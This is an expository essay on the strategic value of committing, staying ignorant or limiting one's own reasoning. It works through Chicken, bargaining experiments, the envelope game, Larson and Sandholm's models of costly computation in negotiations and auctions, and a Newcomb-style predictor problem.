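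In some situations, it helps to understand the other party better. Schelling considers someone who is holding a bear by the tail and would let go if the bear could make a binding promise not to attack. A bear that can't work out what the person is thinking has to be told what to promise. If it can't receive messages either, the person can't safely let go and the bear can't get free.

### When both drivers can commit

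Suppose that, before the game, each driver either commits to going straight or waits, without knowing the other's choice. Both then see who has committed. A driver who waited swerves if the other has committed. If both waited, they play the mixed equilibrium, and each expects a payoff of 2.5.

| | Second driver commits | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver commits** | −5, −5 | 5, 1 |
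| **First driver waits** | 1, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is Chicken again, except that mutual restraint now pays 2.5 instead of 3. It has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, and a third that treats the drivers alike. In the third, let q be the probability that each driver commits. Each can then expect

- −5q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 10q from committing,
- q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 − 1.5q from waiting.

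These are equal when 8.5q = 2.5, so q = 5/17, or about 29%. Each driver's expected payoff is 5 − 50/17, or about 2.06, compared with 2.5 if neither had been able to commit.

The drivers crash if both commit, which happens with probability 25/289. They also crash if both wait and then both go straight, which happens with probability 144/289 × 1/16 = 9/289. The total probability of a crash is 34/289, or about 12%, nearly twice the original 6%.

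Schelling describes the same danger in bargaining by letter. An offer binds its sender once it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two incompatible offers cross in the post, there is no sale. Before signing, each party therefore has to consider whether the other has already signed.

Each driver still wants to be able to commit. Having the option raises a driver's payoff from 2.5 to 5 if the other driver lacks it, and from 1 to 2.06 if the other driver has it. The choice of whether to fit a removable steering wheel is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Both drivers would fit one and get 2.06 each, although each would get 2.5 if neither did.

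The loss depends on how bad a crash is. If the payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −5, each driver would commit only about 2% of the time, and the option would lower the expected payoff only from 2.96 to 2.92. The chance of a crash would still double, but from a much lower level.

A third party could help by deciding who goes first, like the bystander in Schelling who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. If a coin toss decides which driver goes straight, each driver's expected payoff is 3 and they never crash. But a driver who can commit before the coin lands gets 5 instead of 3 if the other waits for the result. If both can do this, they are back in the original game of Chicken, with an expected payoff of 2.5. Adding earlier opportunities to commit makes things worse. One more round before the one in the table would reduce the expected payoff from 2.06 to about 1.71,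 and drivers who can choose when to commit may end up racing to commit first.

### Proving that one has not thought

A driver who throws out the steering wheel can point to it lying in the road, but one who claims not to have worked out the other's move has no comparable evidence, because the calculation may take a fraction of a second and leave no trace. The driver can't credibly promise to forget the answer either, since, as Schelling puts it, "no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something".

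The proof doesn't have to be conclusive. Suppose a driver claims to be going straight without looking, and the other driver thinks there is a probability h that the first is secretly watching and will swerve if necessary. Swerving gives the other driver 1, and going straight gives an expected 5h − 5(1 − h) = 10h − 5. Going straight is better only if h is above 0.6, so the claim works if the other driver is at least 40% confident that it is true.

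Even 40% is hard to reach with words alone. If the other driver swerves, a driver who only pretends not to look gets 5, the same as one who really isn't looking. If the other driver goes straight, the pretender gets 1 and the genuine driver gets −5. Anyone able to pretend would therefore rather do that than stop looking, and the other driver can work this out. To be convincing, a driver needs evidence that they couldn't be pretending. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

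If the driver is a program, its code may be publishable. A program whose only instruction is to go straight is easy to check. With a longer program, the reader has to find out whether any part of it forecasts the opponent, and no general method can do this for every program. The reader also needs to know that the published program is the one that will drive, and that nobody will replace it before the game. Schelling makes a similar distinction between showing someone a loaded gun and only claiming to have one.

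Limited hardware is less convincing than it might seem, because a machine that can't do a calculation can still receive the answer from a bigger machine elsewhere. The driver could show that the machine was busy by making it solve a puzzle that takes all the available time, much as the automata in Neyman's repeated games fill their memory with a prescribed string of moves. That still doesn't prove that the driver had no second machine.

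Slow hardware also doesn't protect a driver from an opponent who wants to be understood. Forecasting a complicated opponent may take a lot of computation, but an opponent who has thrown out the steering wheel is very easy to forecast. To be safe from this tactic, a driver has to be unable to receive even the simplest message, not just bad at hard calculations.

A deadline is useful because both drivers can see the clock. But it rules out a long calculation only if the driver couldn't have done it in advance, so the details of the game have to stay unknown until the clock starts. The deadline also applies to the opponent, who needs enough time to see the commitment and swerve. If forecasting the opponent's move is as quick as noticing a commitment, no deadline can prevent the forecast and still leave the opponent time to notice the commitment.

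The last candidate is a delegate with fixed instructions. Schelling describes an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most 16,000 dollars and can't meet again for several months. A messenger too far away to receive new orders in time has the same advantage. The arrangement can fail if the delegate has secret instructions to give way if necessary, has a hidden line of communication, or decides to be sensible. If both sides send such delegates with incompatible instructions, they can't reach an agreement, which is also the result when two letters cross.

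However, if the instructions really are fixed, the person who wrote them can't change their own move even if they forecast the opponent's perfectly. It is therefore usually easier to prove that thinking can't affect the action than to prove that no thinking has taken place. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. A time lock on a bank vault works the same way, since a manager who understands a robber's threat still can't open the door.

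## Chosen ignorance in bargaining and in long-term cooperation

A driver in Chicken struggles to prove that they haven't worked out the other driver's move. Ignorance can be easier to prove in bargaining, because bargainers are often avoiding just one message, such as the other side's demand, which a third party can withhold.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose two players have 10 units to divide. The proposer writes down how many whole units to claim, and then the responder does the same. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

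A responder who sees the proposer's demand does best by asking for whatever is left. The proposer can foresee this and demand 9, which leaves the responder with 1. (Demanding all 10 is riskier, because the responder then gets nothing anyway and has no reason to keep the demands compatible.)

Now suppose a referee hides the proposer's demand until the responder has written one too, and the proposer knows this. Neither can react to the other, so the game works as if they wrote their demands at the same time. Any two demands that add up to 10 now form an equilibrium, since a player who asked for more would get nothing, and one who asked for less would leave units unclaimed. The proposer may still get 9, but both may get 5, or the responder may get 9.

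Not looking therefore removes the proposer's advantage of moving first, but it doesn't give that advantage to the responder. The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to ask for, and those expectations can be wrong. In one equilibrium, for example, each player asks for 4 with probability 2/3 and for 6 with probability 1/3. One time in nine, both ask for 6 and get nothing, and each averages 4. The responder still does much better than when a proposer demands 9 and leaves 1.

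As in Chicken, the limit helps only if the other player knows about it. A responder who decides in private whether to look does best by looking, so the proposer demands 9.

### Learning not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether bargainers would choose not to see the other side's demand. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen, who each played 15 rounds as either a proposer or a responder. In each round, participants divided 100 points, worth about $3.60, with a randomly chosen partner. In the main treatment, responders decided whether to see the proposer's demand, and proposers learned of this decision before making the demand. In another treatment proposers didn't learn of it, and in a third responders always saw the demand. The table gives average points.

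| | Proposer demanded | Responder demanded | Proposer earned | Responder earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responder always sees the demand** | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| **Responder chose to look, proposer knows** | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| **Responder chose not to look, proposer knows** | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| **Responder chose not to look, proposer doesn't know** | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

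When proposers knew that the responder hadn't looked, almost 90% of the players in each role asked for exactly 50. When proposers didn't know, they asked for about 60 and responders who hadn't looked asked for about 49, so both often ended up with nothing.

Responders took time to discover the advantage of not looking. In the main treatment, fewer than 40% avoided the information at first, but more than 85% did by the end. Those who had earned more after not looking were more likely to do it again. When proposers couldn't learn of the decision, most responders correctly chose to look from the start. In an earlier experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, many people in a simulated market waited to see their rival's output although moving first was always better, and they were slow to stop. Poulsen and Roos suggest that the harm of looking is easier to notice when people are simply dividing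 money.

The responders who chose to look may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so comparing whole treatments is safer. Responders averaged about 42 points over all rounds of the main treatment, including those in which they looked, against 34.6 in the treatment where they always saw the demand. Proposers averaged about 46 in the main treatment and 48.9 in the other.

The gain is far smaller than the theory predicts, because proposers who faced an informed responder rarely dared to ask for 99. Responders often punished high demands at their own expense. In the treatment where they always saw the demand, 70% of those facing a demand of 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing.

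### Ignorance as an excuse

In an ultimatum game, the responder can accept the proposer's offer or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied proposers who didn't know what their offer was worth to the responder. The 592 participants in Cologne each played once. The proposer chose between two offers, and a random draw decided what each offer paid. In half the cases, the first offer was better for both players. In the other half, it gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while the second offer split the money almost equally. The responder always knew which case applied.

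The next table shows how often responders accepted the €1 offer. In the last two rows, proposers who tried to find out succeeded only half the time, so responders couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried.

| What the proposer knew | Responders who accepted €1 |
|---|---|
| **Automatically told which case applied** | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| **Had no way to find out** | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| **Chose to find out** | 14 of 35 (40%) |
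| **Chose not to find out** | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| **Tried to find out and succeeded** | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Ignorant, but may have tried** | 21 of 31 (68%) |

In each comparison, responders were more forgiving of an ignorant proposer. But the groups are small, so the difference between 58% and 40% could easily be chance, and the other two differences are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked the 35 responders who faced an informed proposer what they would have done if that proposer had chosen not to find out. Of these, 21 said they would have accepted, compared with the 14 who actually did.

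About a quarter of proposers chose to stay ignorant when responders could learn of that choice. One of them said the aim was "to have an excuse for offering option A", the greedy offer. When responders couldn't learn of the choice, only 12% stayed ignorant.

This is a weaker form of bargaining power than in the demand game. A responder who cared only about money would take the €1 whatever the proposer knew, so the proposer's ignorance matters only to responders who judge intentions. In the demand game, ignorance should help even among players who care only about their own payoff.

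Ignorance can also weaken a negotiator's position. Conrads and Irlenbusch recall that when Roth and Murnighan left one negotiator unaware of how much money there was to divide, the other side exploited this by offering less. But they also describe an ultimatum game by Poulsen and Tan in which proposers could first look up the smallest offer the responder would accept. Responders demanded higher minimums when proposers had this option, which put the proposers at a disadvantage.

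### Losing track of the deadline

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, although players in most standard models agree at once. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) explains the delay with a bargainer who doesn't know the date. A proposer makes one offer per period until the deadline, and both players get nothing if they haven't agreed by then. With 10 units to divide, a greedy offer gives the proposer 7.5 and the responder 2.5, and a fair offer gives each 5.

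A responder who can count the periods would accept a greedy offer in the last period rather than get nothing. By backward induction, the proposer makes a greedy offer in the first period and the responder accepts it.

Wittbrodt's responder can't tell one period from another or remember earlier offers. Such a responder might be a company or a prosecutor's office whose negotiators change without briefing each other. Accepting a greedy offer at once is still an equilibrium, but if the players are patient enough, there are two more. In one, the proposer always makes fair offers. The responder would take a greedy offer as a sign that bargaining was still at an early stage, and would reject it in the hope of a fair one next time.

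In the other, both players randomise. With two periods and no cost of waiting, it works as follows.

1. The responder accepts greedy offers with probability 2/3. In the last period, the proposer can then expect 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 from a greedy offer, the same as from a fair one.
2. The proposer makes a greedy offer in the first period. In the second, the offer is greedy with probability 3/5 and fair with probability 2/5.
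3. A responder who reaches the second period can expect 2/5 × 5 + 3/5 × 2/3 × 2.5 = 3.
4. The first period always brings a greedy offer, while the second brings one with probability 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5. When a greedy offer arrives, the chance that it is the first is therefore 1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6.
5. Rejecting it is worth 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, exactly as much as accepting it.

The responder can thus rationally reject a final ultimatum, because they don't know it is final. This is why the proposer sometimes makes a fair offer at the end.

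In this equilibrium the responder gains little, averaging 2.67 instead of 2.5. The proposer's average falls from 7.5 to 6.67, and the two fail to reach a deal one time in 15. A responder who secretly knew the date could average 3.5 by rejecting the first offer and accepting the second, whatever it was. If the proposer knew that the responder knew the date, the responder's average would fall back to 2.5.

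The responder's advantage also depends on the proposer having few offers to choose from. Suppose the proposer can offer any fraction of the 10 units, waiting has some cost, and later offers don't depend on earlier ones. Whatever the responder hopes to get by waiting, the proposer can offer slightly less now and the responder will take it, so the responder ends up with nothing. Wittbrodt shows that delay survives under these conditions only if the gap between possible offers is large enough, as it might be when the assets can't be divided.

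*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who have a reason to hold out that doesn't involve ignorance. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player can stick to their own or accept what the other's demand leaves them. Accepting carries a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If both stick to their demands, they start again in the next period.

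For example, suppose one player demands 7 of the 10 units, the other demands 5, and a player who backs down loses 2 for every unit conceded. The second player would receive 3 by backing down but lose 4 for conceding two units, and so is better off refusing. If the first player had demanded only 6, the second would have received 4 and lost 2, and might have given in. An extreme demand therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment.

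Players in Dutta's model may take time to agree, but when they do, they divide everything. Their commitment also holds however much they learn. A bargainer who would lose by conceding can still refuse after learning the date and the other side's demand, whereas Wittbrodt's responder loses their bargaining power as soon as someone openly tells them the date.

### Cooperating without looking

In all these examples, ignorance helps a player get more from an opponent. It can also help by making a partner feel safe. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of a colleague asked to proofread a paper. People are impressed if the colleague agrees at once, and wary if the colleague first asks how many pages it has.

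Their "envelope game" has two players and repeats the following steps.

1. An envelope contains the temptation to defect, which is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. Player 1 decides whether to open it.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both decisions, leaves or stays. If player 2 stays, there is another round with probability w.

In each round, cooperation pays a to player 1 and b to player 2. If player 1 defects, player 1 gets the temptation, c_L or c_H, both greater than a, and player 2 gets a negative payoff, d. Because d is low enough that pb + (1 − p)d is below zero, player 2 does better to leave a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

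Cooperating in every round is worth a + wa + w²a + … = a/(1 − w) to player 1. Whether player 1 would rather defect depends on what makes player 2 leave.

Suppose first that player 2 leaves if player 1 opens the envelope or defects. A player 1 who opens it has already lost the partnership, and so may as well defect whatever is inside. This pays the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

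a/(1 − w) ≥ p c_L + (1 − p) c_H.

Now suppose that player 2 objects only to defection. Player 1 can open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is low, and wait for a high one. Cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only if the partnership is worth more than even the high temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_H.

Between the two thresholds, player 1 can sustain cooperation only by not looking. For instance, let a and b be 1, w and p be 0.9, the low temptation 2, the high temptation 20 and the harm from a defection −15. The partnership is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each player. This is more than the average temptation of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 but less than the high temptation of 20.

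If player 2 couldn't see whether player 1 had looked, player 1 would open every envelope and defect on finding 20. Player 2 would lose an average of 0.6 per round and so would leave at the first opportunity. Player 1, expecting this, would defect immediately. Player 1 would then average 3.8 and player 2 would get −15, although each could have had 10.

Player 2 may leave someone who looked and then cooperated, because a player 1 who looks will defect when the temptation is high. Hoffman and colleagues therefore argue that player 2 should pay attention to looking if there is even a small chance of it. They also simulated two populations whose members adopted strategies in proportion to their success. From random starting points, some populations settled on cooperating without looking, even though nobody in them had worked out why it was beneficial.

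Looking is harmless if no temptation is large enough to outweigh the partnership, or if defections do little damage. Hoffman and colleagues mention a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose a more valuable relationship by doing so. You have no reason to mind if this partner calculates.

The model assumes that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues compare this with an older theory by the economist Robert Frank, in which people in love visibly commit themselves to staying with a partner. Critics objected that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that gathering information about the alternatives is hard to hide, because it shows in the questions people ask and how long they take to answer.

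### Who wants the envelope opened

The responder in the demand game and player 1 in the envelope game both gain by not looking, but only if the other player knows they haven't looked. When the responder stays ignorant, the proposer may get 5 units instead of 9, so the proposer would pay up to 4 units to have the responder see the demand. Player 2 in the envelope game, by contrast, would pay to keep the envelope shut.

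A bargainer who stays ignorant to extract concessions therefore has to guard against an opponent who wants to inform them. Someone who stays ignorant to reassure a partner can expect the partner to help them stay that way, but may still become informed through their own curiosity or through an outsider with a better offer.

In Poulsen and Roos's main treatment, proposers earned about 46 points whether or not the responder looked, because the equal split avoided rejections, which lost both sides points.

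### Not looking and not thinking

Habit is a simpler explanation for quick, uncalculating cooperation than a wish to reassure others. Cooperating usually benefits people in everyday life, so they may do it by habit to save the effort of thinking. If so, they should cooperate this way whether or not anyone is watching.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments. The first let people choose whether to see exactly what cooperating would cost them, and the second measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. People who cooperated without calculating seemed more trustworthy to others than those who calculated first, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

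A larger study casts doubt on at least part of this. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments, including this one. For this experiment, they used 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. Their estimate also differed significantly from the original. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists no other attempt. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one central result from each paper and caution that the outcome may not extend to a paper's other results.

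Even if every result had held up, most of these experiments would still be about people who avoid seeing something. Poulsen and Roos's software hid a number from responders, but they still had to think about what the proposer would ask for, and most of them correctly expected 50. In the first experiment by Jordan and colleagues, people could likewise decline to see a fact.

Their second experiment comes closer to a limit on reasoning, but time is a rough measure of thought. People may answer at once because they settled on a policy long before, or slowly because they are reading carefully. Conclusions are also harder to avoid than observations. A person can leave an envelope unopened, but someone who has read the terms of a deal may see what they imply without deciding to work it out.

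The human evidence therefore supports only the claim that people can learn to avoid a harmful observation when the game is simple, they see the results after each round, and someone else guarantees their ignorance. An experimenter could test whether people can also learn to avoid a harmful calculation by printing the size of the temptation as a long sum on the outside of the envelope and letting player 2 see whether player 1 picks up a calculator.

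## Deciding what to compute before a negotiation

A bargainer often has to calculate what a deal is worth but has no time to calculate everything. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) studies this problem with two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their parcels and trucks. Finding the best routes is so hard that neither company can expect to do it before the trucks have to leave.

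Each company has a limited number of free computing steps. It can use each step on its own routes, on the other company's routes or on a joint plan, and neither company sees what the other computes. At the deadline, one company offers the other a payment to join its plan, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. If the other accepts, they carry out the proposer's plan and the proposer keeps the rest of the profit. If not, each uses the best routes it has found for itself.

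A performance profile describes how a solution is likely to improve with more computing. Larson and Sandholm represent it as a tree built from past runs of the program. Each node gives the value of a solution after some number of steps, and each branch gives the probability of reaching the next value. If the tree has only one path, the profile is deterministic, and a company knows in advance how good its solution will be after any number of steps.

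In a deliberation equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A strategy specifies what to compute at every step, as well as what to offer and accept.

### Two steps each

Suppose each company has two steps and the profiles are deterministic. The table gives the week's profit in thousands of dollars.

| Steps spent on the problem | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either company's own routes** | 10 | 16 | 16 |
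| **Joint plan** | 20 | 34 | 38 |

A step on the joint plan adds to the profit the companies can share, but a company that uses both steps on it has a fallback of only 10.

If both know that the first company will propose, the second has no use for a joint plan of its own. It works on its own routes and accepts nothing below 16. The first company can then get

- 38 − 16 = 22 by spending both steps on the joint plan,
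- 34 − 16 = 18 by spending one step on each problem,
- 16 by spending both steps on its own routes.

It therefore works only on the joint plan. Larson and Sandholm prove that a company that knows it won't propose can never do better than to work on its own routes. They also prove that with deterministic profiles and a known deadline, the proposer never gains by splitting its steps between the joint plan and its own routes. It will use only one of them, so any work on the other is wasted.

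The proposer's own fallback matters more if a coin toss at the deadline decides who proposes. If both companies spend both steps on the joint plan, each gets 28 when proposing and 10 when receiving, an average of 19. A company could secretly move one step to its own routes and get 24 when proposing and 16 when receiving, an average of 20. But if both are expected to split their steps, each proposer offers 16. A company could then spend both steps on the joint plan, still be offered 16 when receiving, and average 19 instead of the 17 it would get by splitting.

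So a company benefits from having a good fallback when the other company doesn't expect it to have one, and can do without one when the other company does expect it. In the only equilibrium, each company spends both steps on the joint plan with probability 1/4, and otherwise splits them between the joint plan and its fallback. Each company gets 17 on average, and half of the negotiations fail because the proposer offers 10 to a company whose fallback is worth 16.

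Larson and Sandholm prove that some games with an unknown proposer have no equilibrium without randomising. (The conditions they list for their own example can hold only as exact equalities, which would leave both companies indifferent. The numbers above don't have this problem.)

### Uncertain results and deadlines

When profiles are uncertain, a proposer may want to work on the receiver's routes to find out the least the receiver would accept. Suppose the receiver's fallback is equally likely to be 12 or 20, and the proposer could find out which in one step. The proposer's fallback is 10. It has already spent one step on the joint plan, which is worth 34, and a second step would raise that only to 36.

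If it uses the second step on the joint plan, it can offer 20 and keep 16, or offer 12 and average (24 + 10)/2 = 17. If it instead uses the step to learn the receiver's fallback, it can offer exactly that amount and average 34 − 16 = 18.

Larson and Sandholm find the proposer's best strategy by working backwards from the deadline. The proposer may switch problems several times as results come in. If the deadline is uncertain but both companies know its probabilities, the proposer must also allow at each step for time running out, so it can be better to get a usable result early. With deterministic profiles, the proposer never needs to study the receiver's routes, because it already knows what they will be worth.

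Letting the companies bargain while they compute changes little. In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, Larson and Sandholm let them take turns making offers after every step. Neither company makes a serious offer before the deadline unless further computing has stopped improving the solutions. The other company could learn something from an early offer about what its sender has computed, and use this to hold out for more. So bargainers have a reason to delay even if, unlike Wittbrodt's responder, they never lose track of the date.

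If the companies have different deadlines, they must agree by the earlier one. The company with more time can keep improving its own routes afterwards, which strengthens its fallback. But it isn't always in the stronger position, because that also depends on whose turn it is to propose when the first deadline arrives.

### Computing what to bid

Bidders in an auction may also have to compute what an item is worth to them. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm define strong strategic computation as using computing steps on a rival's valuation. In weak strategic computation, a bidder only uses the rival's performance profile to plan its own computing and bids.

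How tempted bidders are to do either depends on the auction and on what limits their computing. In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it. A Dutch auction starts at a high price and lowers it until someone accepts. In both formats, even a bidder with unlimited free computation has reason to guess rivals' values, to avoid paying more than necessary. In a Vickrey auction, the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders who know their own values can simply bid them. The generalised Vickrey auction extends this to bundles of items. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains.

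| Auction | Can strategic computation occur if computing is free but limited? | Can it occur if each step has a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | Yes | Yes |
| **Dutch** | Yes | Yes |
| **Vickrey** | No | Yes |
| **English** | No | Yes |
| **Generalised Vickrey** | Yes | Yes |

With deterministic profiles, only the weak form occurs in the two Vickrey formats.

To see why costs matter in a Vickrey auction, suppose a licence to serve a delivery area is worth nothing to a bidder who hasn't planned how to serve it. Planning costs the bidder 4 and makes the licence worth either 40 or 80, with equal probability. A rival has already planned for free and is equally likely to value the licence at 60 or 100. The bidder profits only if its own value is 80 and the rival's is 60. This happens a quarter of the time and earns the bidder 20, so planning at once is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average.

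The bidder can also work out the rival's value first, at a cost of 1. Half the time the value is 100 and the bidder drops out. Otherwise it plans, and expects 10 − 4 = 6. This strategy is worth 6/2 − 1 = 2, so the bidder studies the rival first. If computing were free but limited, the bidder would save nothing by skipping its own planning, so it would have no reason to study the rival.

In this example the rival gains too, since it gets the licence for nothing whenever the bidder drops out. The seller's average revenue falls from 55 to 25.

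In an English auction, bidders learn some of this information without computing it, as the price rises. A bidder may still use computation to learn a rival's value, so that it can decide whether to stay in before fully working out its own. Larson and Sandholm show that this can happen only if at least two bidders have uncertain profiles.

### Why better rules cannot always prevent it

Time spent studying rivals is time not spent on one's own problem, so an auction designer might look for rules that discourage it. Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, prove that no set of rules can guarantee all of the following for every possible combination of bidders:

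- the organiser does not do the bidders' computing for them,
- no bidder has a reason to compute a rival's value,
- no bidder has a reason to act in a way that would rule out its true value in the eyes of others,
- every participant's behaviour can affect the outcome.

The problem would be trivial without the last condition, because the organiser could draw the winner at random and nobody would study a rival. The first condition rules out an impractical solution in which bidders hand over their algorithms and cost functions and let the organiser work everything out.

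The licence auction shows how the proof works. If the rules don't reveal whether the rival's value is 60 or 100, the bidder uses computation to find out. If the rules reveal it through the rival's own reports or bids, a rival with a value of 60 has a reason to act as if its value were 100, because the bidder would then drop out and the rival would get the licence for nothing.

The theorem shows only that every set of rules fails for some bidders. *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, an earlier version of the work, attributes much of the problem to bidders who can compute a rival's value more easily than their own. Rules might therefore work if bidders' computing costs are similar enough. Larson and Sandholm also suggest having an organiser who knows these costs advise bidders when to compute, or paying bidders with low costs to compute for everyone.

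### How many steps ahead to think

A player who knows every payoff may still have to work out how an opponent will reason. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model a player who does this one step at a time and stops when the next step would take more effort than it seems to be worth. The benefit of a step depends on the game's payoffs, and the effort it takes depends on the player's ability.

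One test of the model uses a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and players who name the same number get 10 extra each. A player who doesn't think about the opponent names 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best response to itself.

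The player compares costs and benefits only one step ahead, because they can't foresee what they haven't thought of yet. Suppose each step seems to be worth 5, the first two cost 3 each, and the third costs 9 but would make the whole pattern obvious. The player stops after two steps. If a larger bonus made each step seem worth 9, they would take the third step and could then follow the pattern to the end.

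How many steps of reasoning a player should act on depends on how many they expect the opponent to take. A player who has thought through five steps, but expects the opponent to take only one and name 19, should name 18. If the opponent seems likely to think further than the player can, the player goes as far as they can. Even a capable opponent may stop early if they underestimate the player, and the player should then stop one step later.

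### What students did when the stakes rose

Alaoui and Penta tried this game on 120 students in Barcelona. They divided half of the students by field, with mathematics and science in one group and humanities in the other. They divided the other half into high and low scorers on a test of logic and strategy. Students knew their opponent's group but saw no results until the end. In one version, they played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing a fellow member. The table shows the average number chosen.

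| Students and bonus | Opponent from own group | Opponent from other group | Number chosen within the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, science or high score, 20 tokens** | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| **Mathematics, science or high score, 80 tokens** | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| **Humanities or low score, 20 tokens** | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| **Humanities or low score, 80 tokens** | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

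The higher bonus significantly lowered the numbers in all six comparisons, as the model predicts. Changing the opponent had less effect. With the small bonus, the first group named higher numbers against the second group, as if they expected that group to think less far ahead, but the rise from 17.3 to 17.7 is significant only at the 10% level. The rise from 17.3 to 18.0 is clearer. The second group barely changed its numbers, which fits the model if people in that group already thought as far ahead as they could against every opponent.

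A higher bonus can also lead a player to name a lower number without thinking more. A player who expects the opponent to name 20, 19, 18 or 17 with probabilities of 20%, 26%, 28% and 26% does best by naming 18 when the bonus is 20 tokens and 17 when it is 80. The drop in the averages is therefore weaker evidence of deeper reasoning than it seems.

Players may also name lower numbers because they expect opponents to think harder for a bigger prize. *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, a follow-up study, tried to separate this effect from changes in the players' own understanding. It found that in some treatments many people played at the limit of their own reasoning, and that a significant fraction considered how strong an incentive others had to think. Standard models of step-by-step reasoning leave out players who believe an opponent can reason further than they can. Halevy, Hoelzemann and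 Kneeland (2025) propose a way to identify such players.

Naming 11, the equilibrium choice, would have earned students the least in nearly every treatment, while the best choices were 17 and 18. A student who worked out the equilibrium could still name 18, so these results don't show that working it out was harmful. Alaoui and Penta point out that in their model the opponent doesn't observe extra reasoning, so it can't backfire by becoming known.

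The model also assumes that people decide when to stop thinking as if they were weighing the costs of further thought against its benefits. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) identify the conditions a person's reasoning must meet for this description to fit. They consider these conditions weak enough to cover many problems, but also discuss behaviour that seems to violate them, such as choking under pressure and an aversion to thinking.

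### Who gains from more computing

When the delivery companies know who will propose, extra computing capacity helps the company that has it. The receiver's first computing step on its own routes raises its payoff from 10 to 16 and lowers the proposer's. The proposer's second step on the joint plan raises its payoff from 18 to 22 and leaves the receiver's at 16.

If a coin toss decides who proposes, extra computing capacity can leave both companies worse off. With one step each, both work on the joint plan and average 17, because a company that switched to its own routes would get only 16. With two steps each, they still average 17, because failed negotiations cancel the gains from better joint plans. If the second step costs 0.5, both companies still take it and end up with 16.5, because a company that refused it while the other took it would average only 16.

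The problem would remain even if the companies could see each other's computing. Each would then openly split its steps to raise the offer it receives. They would always reach an agreement, but each would still average 17 before paying for the second step. To get 19, they would have to commit to using both steps on the joint plan.

These results depend on both companies knowing all the performance profiles. Larson and Sandholm think this is roughly realistic for companies that have solved similar problems for years with similar software. But if one company has secretly improved its software, the other might offer too little and lose the deal.

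Larson and Sandholm's model also doesn't count the computing that companies use to plan their computing. When results are uncertain, their bound on the number of operations needed to find the proposer's best strategy grows extremely fast. With two branches at every node and only five steps, it is on the order of 8^25, or about 4 × 10^22. A company could plan in advance and reuse the plan for similar negotiations. But if it had to start after the parcels arrived, deciding how to use its five steps would take far more computing than the steps themselves provide.

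## Predictors that foresee how an agent will reason

A delivery company that knows its rival's performance profile can estimate, without running the rival's software, how well the rival will plan. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor," in which a predictor uses general knowledge of this kind to forecast an agent's decision. The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent and knows only the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent is much faster and can simulate the predictor exactly.

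1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box holds the million.
2. The prediction is now a known fact, whatever the agent goes on to choose, so the agent takes both boxes for the extra 1,000 dollars.
3. The predictor can work out the first two steps from its general knowledge. It expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

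Neither side makes a false prediction, yet an agent unable to run the simulation could have won the million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post by orthonormal, presents this as a problem where extra computing power appears to hurt the agent.

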